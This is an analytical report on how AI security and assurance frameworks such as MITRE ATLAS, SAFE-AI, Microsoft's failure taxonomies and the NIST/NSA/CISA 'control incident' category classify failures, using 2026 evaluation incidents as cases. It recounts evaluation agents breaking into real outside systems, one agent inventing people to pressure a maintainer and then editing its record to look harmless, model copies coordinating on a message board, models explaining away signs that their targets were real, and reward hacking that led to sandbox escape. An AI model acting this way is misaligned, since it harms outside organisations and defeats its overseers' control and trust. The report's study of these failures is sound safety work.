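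In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

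Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were presumably among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public offers of collaboration and instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

AISI, like OpenAI, partly attributes this behavior to difficult tasks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still behaved this way. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

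After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with access.

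The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The code ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

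The rate of six runs in 141,006 is a poor guide to how often the models would behave like this if they had the chance, because the count covers many kinds of test and the models had been told, wrongly, that nothing they touched was real. Two of the organizations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the incidents to a security failure, but also to two failures of the models. These were motivated reasoning, or explaining away evidence that a target was real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

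The same post describes an experiment that bears on the cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat or already had. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' infrastructure. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't do so to the same degree.

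This experiment is the best evidence so far that rewarding cheating can produce much more harmful behaviour later. The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes it fairly convincing. However, a language model invented the results of each action in the simulations, and Anthropic chose the training environments because they were bad. The experiment shows that cheating in training can have this effect, and OpenAI's retrospective data make it plausible that cheating had this effect in July. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating as the only cause.

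The incidents are hard to explain by weak containment alone. AISI's agents had no barrier to get through, and most of its runs still went as intended. Anthropic's research model stopped in circumstances where Opus 4.7 carried on, although three accidental incidents are far from a controlled comparison. Stronger containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do if they got out.

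### The AI as the adversary

One way to fit these incidents into a catalogue of attacks is to list the AI as the attacker. The security company Deepwatch did this when it mapped the Hugging Face breach to ATT&CK and ATLAS. Under "Intrusion Set", the heading for the group behind a series of attacks, it put "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent". Researchers have also proposed ATT&CK-style matrices for the behaviour of rogue agents.

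The practical case for doing so is strong. On July 12, Hugging Face's defenders would have seen the same traces whether the agents belonged to a spy, a thief or a test. They had to cut off access in any case, and waiting to establish a motive would have given the agents more time. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argues that "the intent matters more than the techniques used." That is probably right for OpenAI when it decides what to change in training, but the techniques mattered more to Hugging Face during the intrusion.

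The OpenAI agents also come much closer than the CoinRun agent to deliberately acting against a system or its owner. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right that there was no malice. But in the reasoning OpenAI published in August, an agent described its actions as an "arguably unauthorized" attack on a third party, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized they were out of scope. A student who broke into a company's office to cheat in an exam would be an intruder, even with nothing against the company. OpenAI fits the role of adversary less well, because it owned the machines that attacked Hugging Face but never intended the attack.

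Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the risks from highly capable AI into four areas according to what drives them. In misuse, a person uses the AI to do harm against its developer's wishes, so the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, so the AI is the adversary. Mistakes are harms the AI causes without realizing it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing any one of them alone wouldn't have prevented the harm.

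The Hugging Face breach fits misalignment better than structural risk. The number of agents involved may make it look structural, but OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping its own tests. The other incidents are harder to classify because the difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the model knew.

| Case | What the model seems to have known | Nearest area |
|---|---|---|
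| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | That the target was real and out of scope | Misalignment |
| Opus 4.7 | At first assumed a simulation, later recognized a real company and carried on | A mistake that became misalignment |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests | Suspected the internet was real, then talked itself out of it | Disputed |
| Anthropic's research model | Assumed a simulation, and stopped on concluding otherwise | Mistake |
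| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Unclear; AISI calls the evidence mixed | Undecided |

Opus 4.7 would change from a blameless tool to an adversary in the middle of a run, with no visible change in what it was doing. A security team can't wait until someone settles whether the model is an adversary. The DeepMind paper recommends treating a model much like an untrusted insider, an employee who already has access. A bank limits what each clerk can do and records what they did, without first deciding which clerks are dishonest. OpenAI's new network restrictions and closer monitoring follow the same principle, and they would help whether the model is hostile, reckless or confused.

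The analogy with a person fails in some important ways. Banks often require two clerks to approve a large payment, assuming they are unlikely to conspire. The agents on OpenAI's message board were mostly copies of one model, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice to approve the first copy's actions. Dismissing the culprit doesn't work in the usual way either, since the next copy will have the same tendencies. OpenAI had to quarantine the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

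It is also unclear which of these agents would be the adversary. Some read the message board and declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it thought it shouldn't harm outside systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. This would count as prompt injection in ATLAS, so the first agent was the victim of one attack while taking part in another.

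Analysts name hacking groups because a group's past behaviour helps to predict its next moves. That works if the group's aims are reasonably stable, as a spy's are. The aims of OpenAI's agents changed as they read each other's messages, and the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later test suggests that the same model can behave very differently with other instructions and software around it. An entry for "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" would therefore give a defender little help in predicting how that model would act as, say, a customer's coding assistant. The tasks, scoring and training would be better guides, but an attacker profile has no obvious place for them.

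Someone designing a sandbox can reasonably treat the AI as the adversary, because they need to assume the worst, but doing so is misleading when explaining what went wrong. Even the designer can miss faults this way, because an insider programme looks for suspicious acts, such as an unusual login or an attempt to reach a forbidden system. The hospital's scheduling agent, which learned to favour letters from the emergency department, would use only the access it was supposed to have. Comparing waiting times by where the letters came from would reveal the fault, but a team looking for an intruder is unlikely to run that comparison.

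## Does MITRE's AI assurance work cover what ATLAS leaves out?

The hospital's scheduling agent favours letters from the emergency department, a fault that no attacker caused. Finding it is a job for AI assurance, MITRE's separate work on whether an AI system does what its owners need at a risk they can accept. MITRE's assurance process can include failures without an attacker, but it gives a team little help in finding a model that has learned the wrong goal. SAFE-AI, the MITRE framework that connects ATLAS to federal security rules, leaves out most failures without an attacker.

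### A process that doesn't need an attacker

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) defines AI assurance as "a process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life, so that it operates effectively and benefits its stakeholders. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) put more weight on evidence, defining assurance as a process that gives "justified confidence" in a system's ability to work with acceptable risk. Neither definition mentions an adversary, and both papers treat security as one source of risk alongside safety, privacy and equity. The 2024 paper also covers minor faults that only make a system less useful.

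A team goes through four steps before deployment and repeats them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The team records the results in an assurance plan, a 13-component document that stays in use as long as the system does.

| Step | What the team starts from | What it does | What it adds to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The problem to solve, the proposed system and its surroundings, foreseeable misuse, known trouble with similar systems | Works out what could matter, and to whom | Tasks, deadlines and responsibilities; a description of the system; testable requirements |
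| Characterize and prioritize risks | Those needs, design details and expert judgement | Estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, and ranks the risks by their effect on the mission | A first risk assessment |
| Evaluate risks | The ranked risks | Tests the parts, the whole system, the system with its users, and the system in operation | A completed risk assessment |
| Manage risks | The test results | Avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk, then evaluates again | Rules for monitoring, changes and incident reports; a record of the risk that remains |

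The amount of testing depends on the stage of the project. Early on, a team may only need to show stakeholders a paper prototype and hear what worries them. Before an agency buys or deploys a system, Robbins and colleagues expect much more rigorous tests.

The plan also specifies who will monitor the system after deployment and how, for example through automatic recording, audits or incident reports. In slides about its assurance laboratory, MITRE (2024) listed model drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change, among the "inevitabilities" that a plan must prepare for. Another part of the plan lists the changes to the system or its operating environment that require the team to repeat the process. This requirement directly addresses distribution shift, and ATLAS has no equivalent. Robbins and colleagues point out, however, that a government office buying an AI system may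 need to write monitoring explicitly into a contract.

### The hospital robot

Robbins and colleagues tried the process on a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot. They describe only the robot in detail. It was a prototype that would find a patient, measure the patient's vital signs with a camera and enter them in the medical record.

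Two hazards worried the team most. The robot could mistake one patient for another, which would put the readings in the wrong record and could lead to the wrong treatment. It could also lose track of its own position. That would usually just waste time, but the team expected it to happen often.

The team changed the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely and independent failures. It also added a separate indoor positioning system to check where the robot was. The team then repeated the process and found 58 relevant risks in the completed system. It tested them offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled.

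Both hazards could be found without considering an attacker. The position check helps regardless of why the robot lost its way. The pilot shows that the process can lead to useful design changes, but it is modest evidence that the process makes systems safe, because the same team developed and assured the robot and the paper gives no failure rates. The team also wrote rules for monitoring and later changes but did not put them into practice, so the pilot did not test the part of the process that follows deployment.

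### Would the process find a wrong goal?

Any robotics team knows to check a robot's navigation, but a wrong goal is harder to anticipate. MITRE's main aid for anticipating such problems is the map of assurance needs in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). Teams use it in the first step of the process, together with a protocol for discovering risks.

The map has 66 needs in 11 categories, with some needs in more than one. Only five needs come under the category Secure. The other needs include Accurate, Unbiased, Robust and Explainable, so the map is far broader than ATLAS. But none is called alignment, goal misgeneralization or specification gaming. The closest are Goal-driven, which appears in three categories, and Support Human Control. Ward and colleagues match Goal-driven partly to "Valid & Reliable" in NIST's risk framework, which suggests they mean a system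 that serves its intended purpose.

This gap probably comes from how Ward and colleagues made the map. They drew the needs from the ten most comprehensive of about 50 frameworks and reports available by mid-2023, then checked the result against a random sample of the others. A concern rarely mentioned in those documents was therefore unlikely to get its own entry. Robbins and colleagues mention "value-based alignment questions" and emergent behaviour, but they don't fill the gap because they never discuss a model that competently pursues an unintended goal.

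Suppose the hospital used the process on its scheduling agent. In the first step, the team would write down a testable requirement that the most urgent patients get the earliest appointments. The team would find the fault at this stage only if somebody asked what else the urgent letters in the training data had in common. The process allows that question but doesn't prompt anyone to ask it. If the team considered whether the agent was goal-driven, they could sincerely answer yes, because the hospital's goal was clear and the agent did well on the training letters.

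The tests might not help either. Suppose the hospital draws n letters at random from those it receives, and a share s of them are urgent letters from family doctors. The chance that the test contains none of these letters is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1%, a test with 100 letters misses them all about 37% of the time, and one with 300 letters about 5% of the time. But before family doctors start sending urgent cases directly, s is zero, so a test of any size will miss them. The team would have to invent such letters or catch the problem after deployment.

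The plan's rules on change probably offer the best chance of catching the problem. If the hospital had listed a new source of referrals as a change requiring new tests, it would have re-evaluated the agent when the family doctors' first letters arrived. Monitoring would also work if it compared waiting times by source, but tracking only the average wait could easily miss the problem.

A demanding robustness test could reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal, even if nobody describes the problem that way. In a presentation, MITRE (2024) described a robust system as one that "performs in varying conditions". The CoinRun agent would fail to meet that description as soon as a tester moved the coin. Training with more varied coin positions, an ordinary remedy for poor robustness, also helped correct its goal. But a tester who expects unfamiliar conditions to make a system clumsy may not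 be looking for one that stays skilful and does the wrong thing. This distinction matters most for agents, which can do more damage when they remain competent.

### What agencies have to show for it

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab on March 25, 2024, at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia (MITRE, 2024). Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that MITRE created the lab because its staff had been getting frequent requests for one-off assessments of AI systems. The lab works on systems at any stage, from an idea to a product in use.

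ATLAS is one of the lab's tools. In 2024 the lab also had an environment for testing applications built on language models, software for measuring how people respond to an interactive AI, and a searchable knowledge base of assurance methods. MITRE planned to add anonymized incidents from the ATLAS community to the knowledge base. Robbins and colleagues don't describe adding failures found in assurance work to ATLAS.

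The five pilots took place in the lab, but Robbins and colleagues don't name a federal agency for any of them. A better documented agency project is MITRE's work for the Defense Department office that oversees developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being built. MITRE had written recommendations, called SEPTAR, on planning early for tests of AI-enabled systems. In June 2025, Pomales (2025) reported that the office was looking for four or five programs to try out the emerging guidance. By September, Pomales (2025) was presenting a way to measure a system's trustworthiness, so that testers could use what they learned about its development to plan the necessary tests.

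So far, the project has produced a method and a plan for trying it. MITRE expects the recommendations to help programs deliver on time, stay within budget and meet their missions' needs. There is little published evidence that they do, and a comparison of programs with and without the method would be far more persuasive.

A second Defense Department project produced *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025), which involved staff from MITRE and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. The department therefore helped to develop assurance methods, but a framework alone is not evidence that the systems assessed with it fail less often.

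MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox is a supercomputer on which agencies can build and try out AI applications. The name is misleading in this context, because it isn't the kind of sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from. The supercomputer cost $20 million (MITRE, 2024) and had 248 NVIDIA H100 chips by March 2026 (MITRE, 2026). Agencies can use it through their existing contracts with MITRE's research centers.

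Manchenton reports in *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox* that the sandbox has hosted experiments to improve weather models, simplify benefits systems and protect critical infrastructure. It also won an industry award. This is evidence that people are using the sandbox, but not that the resulting systems are safe.

After a summit with federal leaders who operate or certify AI systems, MITRE (2024) called the science and engineering of AI assurance "nascent" and reported significant gaps in applying the field's tools to particular uses. In April 2026, MITRE's *AI Assurance* web page still presented the 2024 process as the basis of this work. Some newer work focuses more on security. In December 2025, CyberScoop (2025) reported that NIST and MITRE would set up two AI research centers in a $20 million project, partly to study how AI may affect the cybersecurity of critical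 infrastructure.

### How an ATLAS technique becomes a federal requirement

Federal agencies generally secure their computer systems by following NIST's Risk Management Framework. They choose safeguards, called controls, from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and write them into a security plan. Assessors then check whether the controls are in place. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) set out to fit ATLAS into this process when NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI.

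SAFE-AI includes a table of 40 threats that gives, for each one, a related attack technique, why AI makes the threat worse, and the risk that remains after the controls are applied. The table sorts the controls by whether they protect the system's environment, AI platform, models or data. SAFE-AI lists 100 controls in all. References in the table to an "IRS gatekeeper" and to a Google service for reading documents suggest that some of this material came from work on tax processing.

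Kressel and colleagues, for example, link indirect prompt injection to ATLAS's prompt injection technique, AML.T0051, and then to six controls for the AI platform. The third column below illustrates each control by applying it to the hospital's scheduling agent.

| Control | NIST's name for it | What it could mean for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06 | Least Privilege | The agent can book appointments but cannot open payroll records |
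| AU-06 | Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Staff regularly review what the agent did |
| CM-05 | Access Restrictions for Change | Only named staff can change the agent's configuration |
| SI-03 | Malicious Code Protection | Software scans attachments before the agent opens them |
| SI-04 | System Monitoring | An unusual burst of bookings raises an alarm |
| SI-10 | Information Input Validation | A filter checks letters for planted instructions |

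The security team would write these controls into the system's security plan. Assessors would then interview the system's owners, using questions from SAFE-AI, and draw up a plan that lists any weaknesses and the deadlines for fixing them. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that the controls offer limited protection, because a harmful prompt can come from any data source the owner doesn't control.

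This is an advantage of ATLAS, because an agency may ignore a website about attacks on AI, but it already has staff and procedures to handle a missing SP 800-53 control.

An urgent letter from a family doctor would pass all six controls. The letter is genuine and has no hidden instructions, the agent uses only the access it should have, and nobody has changed the agent's configuration. The logs would show an ordinary booking for next month, and a reviewer would question it only after comparing the date with how ill the patient was.

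Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness, equity, explainability and reliability from SAFE-AI because they don't consider these directly related to security. They note that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks and deserve attention in any "threat-informed defense". A few of the 40 threats in SAFE-AI's table can arise without an attacker, including configuration errors, poor backups and biased data. But the table pairs every threat with an attack technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. It pairs poor backups, for example, with Inhibit System Recovery, the ATT&CK technique in which an adversary stops a victim from restoring data.

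The entry on AI bias comes closest to the hospital's problem. Its description includes "spurious correlations and unrepresentative data sources", which describes well how the agent went wrong. Yet the related technique is Poison Training Data, which involves someone deliberately corrupting the data, and nobody had corrupted the letters. The controls are mostly about security plans, rules of behaviour and keeping track of configurations. One of them, Provenance, requires a record of where data came from, and a careful assessor might notice from that record that every urgent training letter came from one department. None of the controls tests what the model learned from that pattern.

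SAFE-AI does better with agents that have too much power. Under the heading Excessive Agency, Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's functions and permissions to what it needs and requiring human approval for its actions. These limits work regardless of the agent's motives, so they could have reduced the harm from agents like OpenAI's in July 2026. They wouldn't help the hospital much, because the agent has to book appointments to be useful, and a busy clerk could easily approve a booking that looked normal.

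Plain specification gaming presents the same difficulty. If an agent scores well on a badly written metric using only permitted tools, no ATLAS technique describes what it did, so there is no technique to map to a control. An agency could still find the problem through the wider assurance process, if it had funded one. An agency that relied on SAFE-AI alone could complete its security assessment without checking whether the model was pursuing the right goal.

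### MITRE's proposals for AI that acts by itself

MITRE's policy papers are much broader than ATLAS. The 2023 paper divides AI into three categories: AI as part of a larger system, AI that extends what people can do, and AI with its own "agency", the ability to act independently. MITRE discusses ATLAS under the first category. Later that year, MITRE (2023) judged that AI in critical infrastructure generally belonged to the first two categories "at the moment".

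MITRE considers two ways that AI with agency could go wrong. A person could give a system a harmful aim, as somebody did with Chaos-GPT, an experiment whose stated goal was to exterminate humanity. Or a system pursuing an ordinary goal could come up with a harmful sub-task by itself. In 2023, MITRE considered risks from a hostile autonomous AI less likely in the near term than risks from people using AI to do harm.

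MITRE argues that an intruder has to use the same tactics and techniques to break in whether it is a person, a person with AI or a malicious AI agent, so hardening infrastructure protects against all of them. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, since its stages fitted ATT&CK even though nobody had directed it. The argument doesn't work for systems like the hospital's agent, which already has legitimate access and causes harm by using it badly.

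The paper also describes risk in terms of threat actors, "intentional or not", who exploit vulnerabilities. This is broader than ATLAS, where an adversary acts deliberately. In the hospital example, it would make the family doctors unintentional threat actors whose letters exploit a vulnerability in the agent. That description is possible, but it directs attention to the doctors, who did nothing wrong, and away from the data from which the agent learned its goal.

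In addition to hardening, MITRE asked the government in 2023 to fund research on alignment, which it described as a way to reduce the risk from people giving AI dangerous tasks and from unwanted emergent behaviour. The first task would be to agree on a common vocabulary. MITRE opposed limits on progress towards more general AI because it thought they would block benefits and probably couldn't work worldwide. Instead it proposed safe research environments with regulated guidelines, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories.

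The containment proposal looks sensible after the incidents of 2026, in which AI companies' own tests reached outside organizations. But the paper doesn't include a design for a secure test environment or explain how to tell when one has failed, and OpenAI's sandboxes show how much those details matter. MITRE also wanted the law to hold people responsible if they gave a self-directed system goals that led to harm, including researchers who did so by accident.

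MITRE's explanation of where an AI's goals come from is less convincing. MITRE treats purpose as a human quality that an AI either receives as an instruction or infers from human behaviour and artifacts. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit this easily, because nobody told it to run right and it wasn't imitating a person. It learned to run right because doing so happened to coincide with the reward. The game's levels could count as human artifacts, but only if the term is so broad that it no longer helps a developer know what to look for.

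A year later, MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration, kept the proposals on alignment and safe research environments. It also recommended requiring an assurance plan for AI systems and, within the first year, increasing federal funding for alignment research. MITRE wrote that risks arise "not only from malicious action" but also from the nature of the algorithms, and gave bias and performance drift as examples.

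In the memo, MITRE also proposed a new information-sharing center to circulate real "assurance incidents", working with a national incident database like ATLAS. The ATLAS format makes this difficult because every step of a case study needs an adversary's tactic. If the hospital discovered why its agent was making family doctors' patients wait, it could record the fault in its own assurance plan, but it couldn't properly enter it in ATLAS to warn other hospitals.

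## How do other taxonomies make room for failures without an attacker?

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both attacks and accidents, describing 11 intentional and 6 unintentional failures of machine learning (ML). Two of the people who wrote it also contributed to the threat matrix that Microsoft and MITRE released a year later, which became ATLAS. Several other groups have since tried to fit both kinds of failure into one scheme. They sort failures by different criteria, such as whether anyone meant harm, what kind of harm resulted or who gave the AI its instructions. The choice of criterion largely determines whether a scheme has a place for a misgeneralized goal.

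### Microsoft's list of 2019

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary for attacks on ML, which had been the subject of more than 200 papers in two years. They defined an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary who wants to mislead the system, infer its private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system itself produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

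| Unintentional failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from what the designers wanted | A public collection of AI systems that gamed their objectives |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase in its path |
| Distributional shifts | The system can't adapt to a changed environment | Agents that avoided lava in training fail when researchers move the lava slightly |
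| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody has altered | Testers search for inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Common corruption | Ordinary disturbances confuse the system | Fog or a change in brightness makes image recognition much less accurate |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions | A team prepares for doctored stop signs but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

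Covering attacks and unintended failures in one document helps readers see when both involve much the same weakness in the model. For example, an attacker can add noise to an X-ray so that a model calls a healthy scan abnormal, and fog can confuse a camera with no attacker present. The attacks also resemble the unintended failures in that seven of the eleven, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, don't involve breaking any access rule in the traditional sense, because any user can send a strange input.

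The list by Siva Kumar and colleagues predates the paper on CoinRun and doesn't include goal misgeneralization. The two nearest entries don't fit it. Reward hacking requires a wrong reward, and distributional shifts involve systems that lose their competence, like the agents that ran into lava. The CoinRun agent had the right reward and kept its skill. Siva Kumar and colleagues could have added goal misgeneralization as a seventh row without changing anything else, while MITRE would have to change its definition of a tactic.

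The half of the list that covers accidents was less detailed from the start. For each attack, the list records whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks an access rule. For the accidents, the matching column repeats the entry "Safety of the system" six times.

Microsoft then based its working procedures on the attack half of the list. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, published the same month, November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) organized their advice to engineers around the list but called it an "Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Taxonomy". In a companion guide to triage, they acknowledged that the research also covered accidental behaviour but said they were covering only the malicious kind. Siva Kumar co-wrote both guides. By the end of the year, Microsoft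 engineers had a procedure for handling a poisoned data set, but failures without an attacker, such as a knocked-down stop sign, were only listed in a table.

The threat matrix followed in October 2020. MITRE's *Contributors* page for it includes the 2019 list's two Microsoft authors, Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover, but not its three Harvard authors, David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salome Viljoen. Blake Strom, first author of the paper that set out ATT&CK's design, is also listed under Microsoft. Microsoft presented the matrix as a way to organize the techniques of "malicious adversaries", and mentioned the 2019 list only as a separate resource.

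The matrix probably leaves out accidents because Microsoft wrote it for security analysts, whose job is to deal with attacks. The dates don't support attributing the omission to the Harvard authors' departure, since Microsoft's own guides had already left accidents out.

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the 2019 list and uses four of its six accidents as examples of unintentional failure. In 1994, Peter Neumann had already put wilful misuse of computers in the same classification as faulty requirements, chip flaws and inadvertent mistakes. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which reproduces Neumann's table, warns that the word "misuse" implies a deliberate act and so excludes failures that begin with an oversight.

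### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Siva Kumar later contributed to a broader list, which Microsoft published in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, describe 27 ways AI agents can fail. Sixteen are security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity. The other eleven are safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The list also separates failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems share. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the work as a continuation of both the 2019 list and the matrix.

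Security and safety in this taxonomy are kinds of damage, and either can occur without an attacker. One security failure is excessive agency. In the example given, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee. In a safety example, an agent has to keep adding entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old ones.

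The hospital's scheduling agent, which puts family doctors' urgent patients behind those from the emergency department, almost fits an entry about unfair allocation. The entry's example is an agent that manages calendars for a global organization and favours staff in the United States. But Bryan and colleagues expect this failure where designers set no explicit priorities, and the hospital had a rule that the most urgent patients go first. A team that followed the entry would check for such a rule and find it, which would not help them trace the problem to the training letters that caused it.

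Bryan and colleagues put wrong goals in a separate list of effects. They use "agent misalignment" for an agent that pursues something its user or creator doesn't want, and say that it can result from an attack or arise benignly from problems in data or models. This approach is useful because an investigator can record what the agent did before anyone knows why. But they don't apply the label consistently. Among the ten failures unique to agents, they list agent misalignment as a likely effect of all six security failures and none of the four safety failures. They don't use the label even for the agent that emptied its database.

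The next version, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), adds seven categories, six of which involve a hostile act, such as planting instructions in a tool's description. The seventh covers agents that reveal how they work, which matters mainly because it helps attackers. Another new category, goal hijacking, covers instructions that look like part of the job but redirect the agent to another goal. A hijacked agent could behave just like one with a misgeneralized goal, so a team that finds only the hijacking entry will probably search for planted text, possibly for a long time, even if there is none.

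The choice of evidence probably explains much of this. The first version drew on interviews, design reviews and Microsoft's early experience. The second drew on a year of red-team exercises against working agents, and red teams mostly find attacks because that is what they look for. Those exercises produced better evidence, but it is little help in estimating how often agents go wrong when nobody is trying to make them.

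### The control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies defined a category that excludes attackers altogether. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (NSA is the National Security Agency.) The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI, so their full term is "SI control incident". An event has to meet four conditions:

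- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed them to take those actions.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed that limit to define the task or to keep people in charge.

The second condition is what the agencies mean by "uninstructed", and it applies to the action rather than the task. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking problems, but nobody told them to break into Hugging Face.

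If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the agencies consider the action instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. They take the same view of a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it and can trigger with a chosen signal. They don't treat the action in either case as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion covers only intentional backdoors, so a model that picked up an equally dangerous habit by accident could still cause a control incident.

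NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can therefore be both. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, whether or not the agents count as "the adversary". Classifying the event this way seems clearly better than listing the AI among hacking groups. A control incident need not involve hacking, since an agent might move machinery, contact outsiders or make a payment without permission.

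Four invented examples show where the definition draws its lines.

| Example | Who directed the action? | Did it break the operator's limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice tells a bookkeeping agent to pay a stranger, and it does | An adversary | Yes | Cybersecurity incident only |
| A research agent can't open an article, so it finds a librarian's password in an old file and logs in | Nobody | Yes | Both kinds of incident |
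| The hospital's agent books family doctors' urgent patients for next month | Nobody | Probably not, since booking appointments is its job | Probably neither |
| An administrator accidentally lets a bookkeeping agent edit payroll. Its operator tells it to correct errors in the accounts, and it changes three salaries | Arguably the operator | Arguably | Hard case |

There is a good argument for calling the payroll case a control incident. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as one form a control incident could take. They also include implicit limits, and most people in an accounts office would know not to change a salary without approval. But the operator asked for corrections, salaries are part of the accounts, and the agent had permission to edit them. On that reading, the agent carried out a change that the operator had ordered without realizing it.

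The answer should probably depend on what the operator had told the agent about its limits. If the instructions confined it to suppliers' invoices, editing payroll was a control incident, whatever the administrator had done. If nobody had mentioned any limit, that label would direct attention to the agent when the administrator's mistake and the vague instruction need fixing first. The agencies recommend telling agents clearly what the task includes and what is off limits, which would prevent many such disputes.

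The hospital case shows a bigger gap. The agent's misgeneralized goal harms patients, but the agent never leaves its job or evades supervision. If failing to put the "most urgent first" counted as breaking a policy, so would every badly performed task. The category would then include any agent that makes a serious mistake, and a response team would soon stop paying attention to it. The agencies were right to include only agents that exceed their operators' limits, even though this leaves the hospital's problem for others to address.

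The definition also doesn't specify a cause. It covers an agent that breaks its limits because of a misgeneralized goal, a badly written score or confusion. The agencies therefore recommend measures that don't depend on the cause: having ways to shut agents down quickly, limiting communication between agents and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weak points.

To apply the category, someone has to establish that nobody instructed the agent, and a victim such as Hugging Face usually can't. The category is therefore most useful to the organizations that run the agents, which are the agencies' intended readers. The agencies also ask these organizations to prepare for near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't.

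NIST is considering the wider problem separately. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces IR 8621, a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so its scope would include the hospital's agent. It presents participants' views and sets no rules. But NIST lists an update of its cybersecurity incident response guidelines as future work, which could eventually affect how organizations handle both attacks and failures without an attacker.

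### Four more ways to sort

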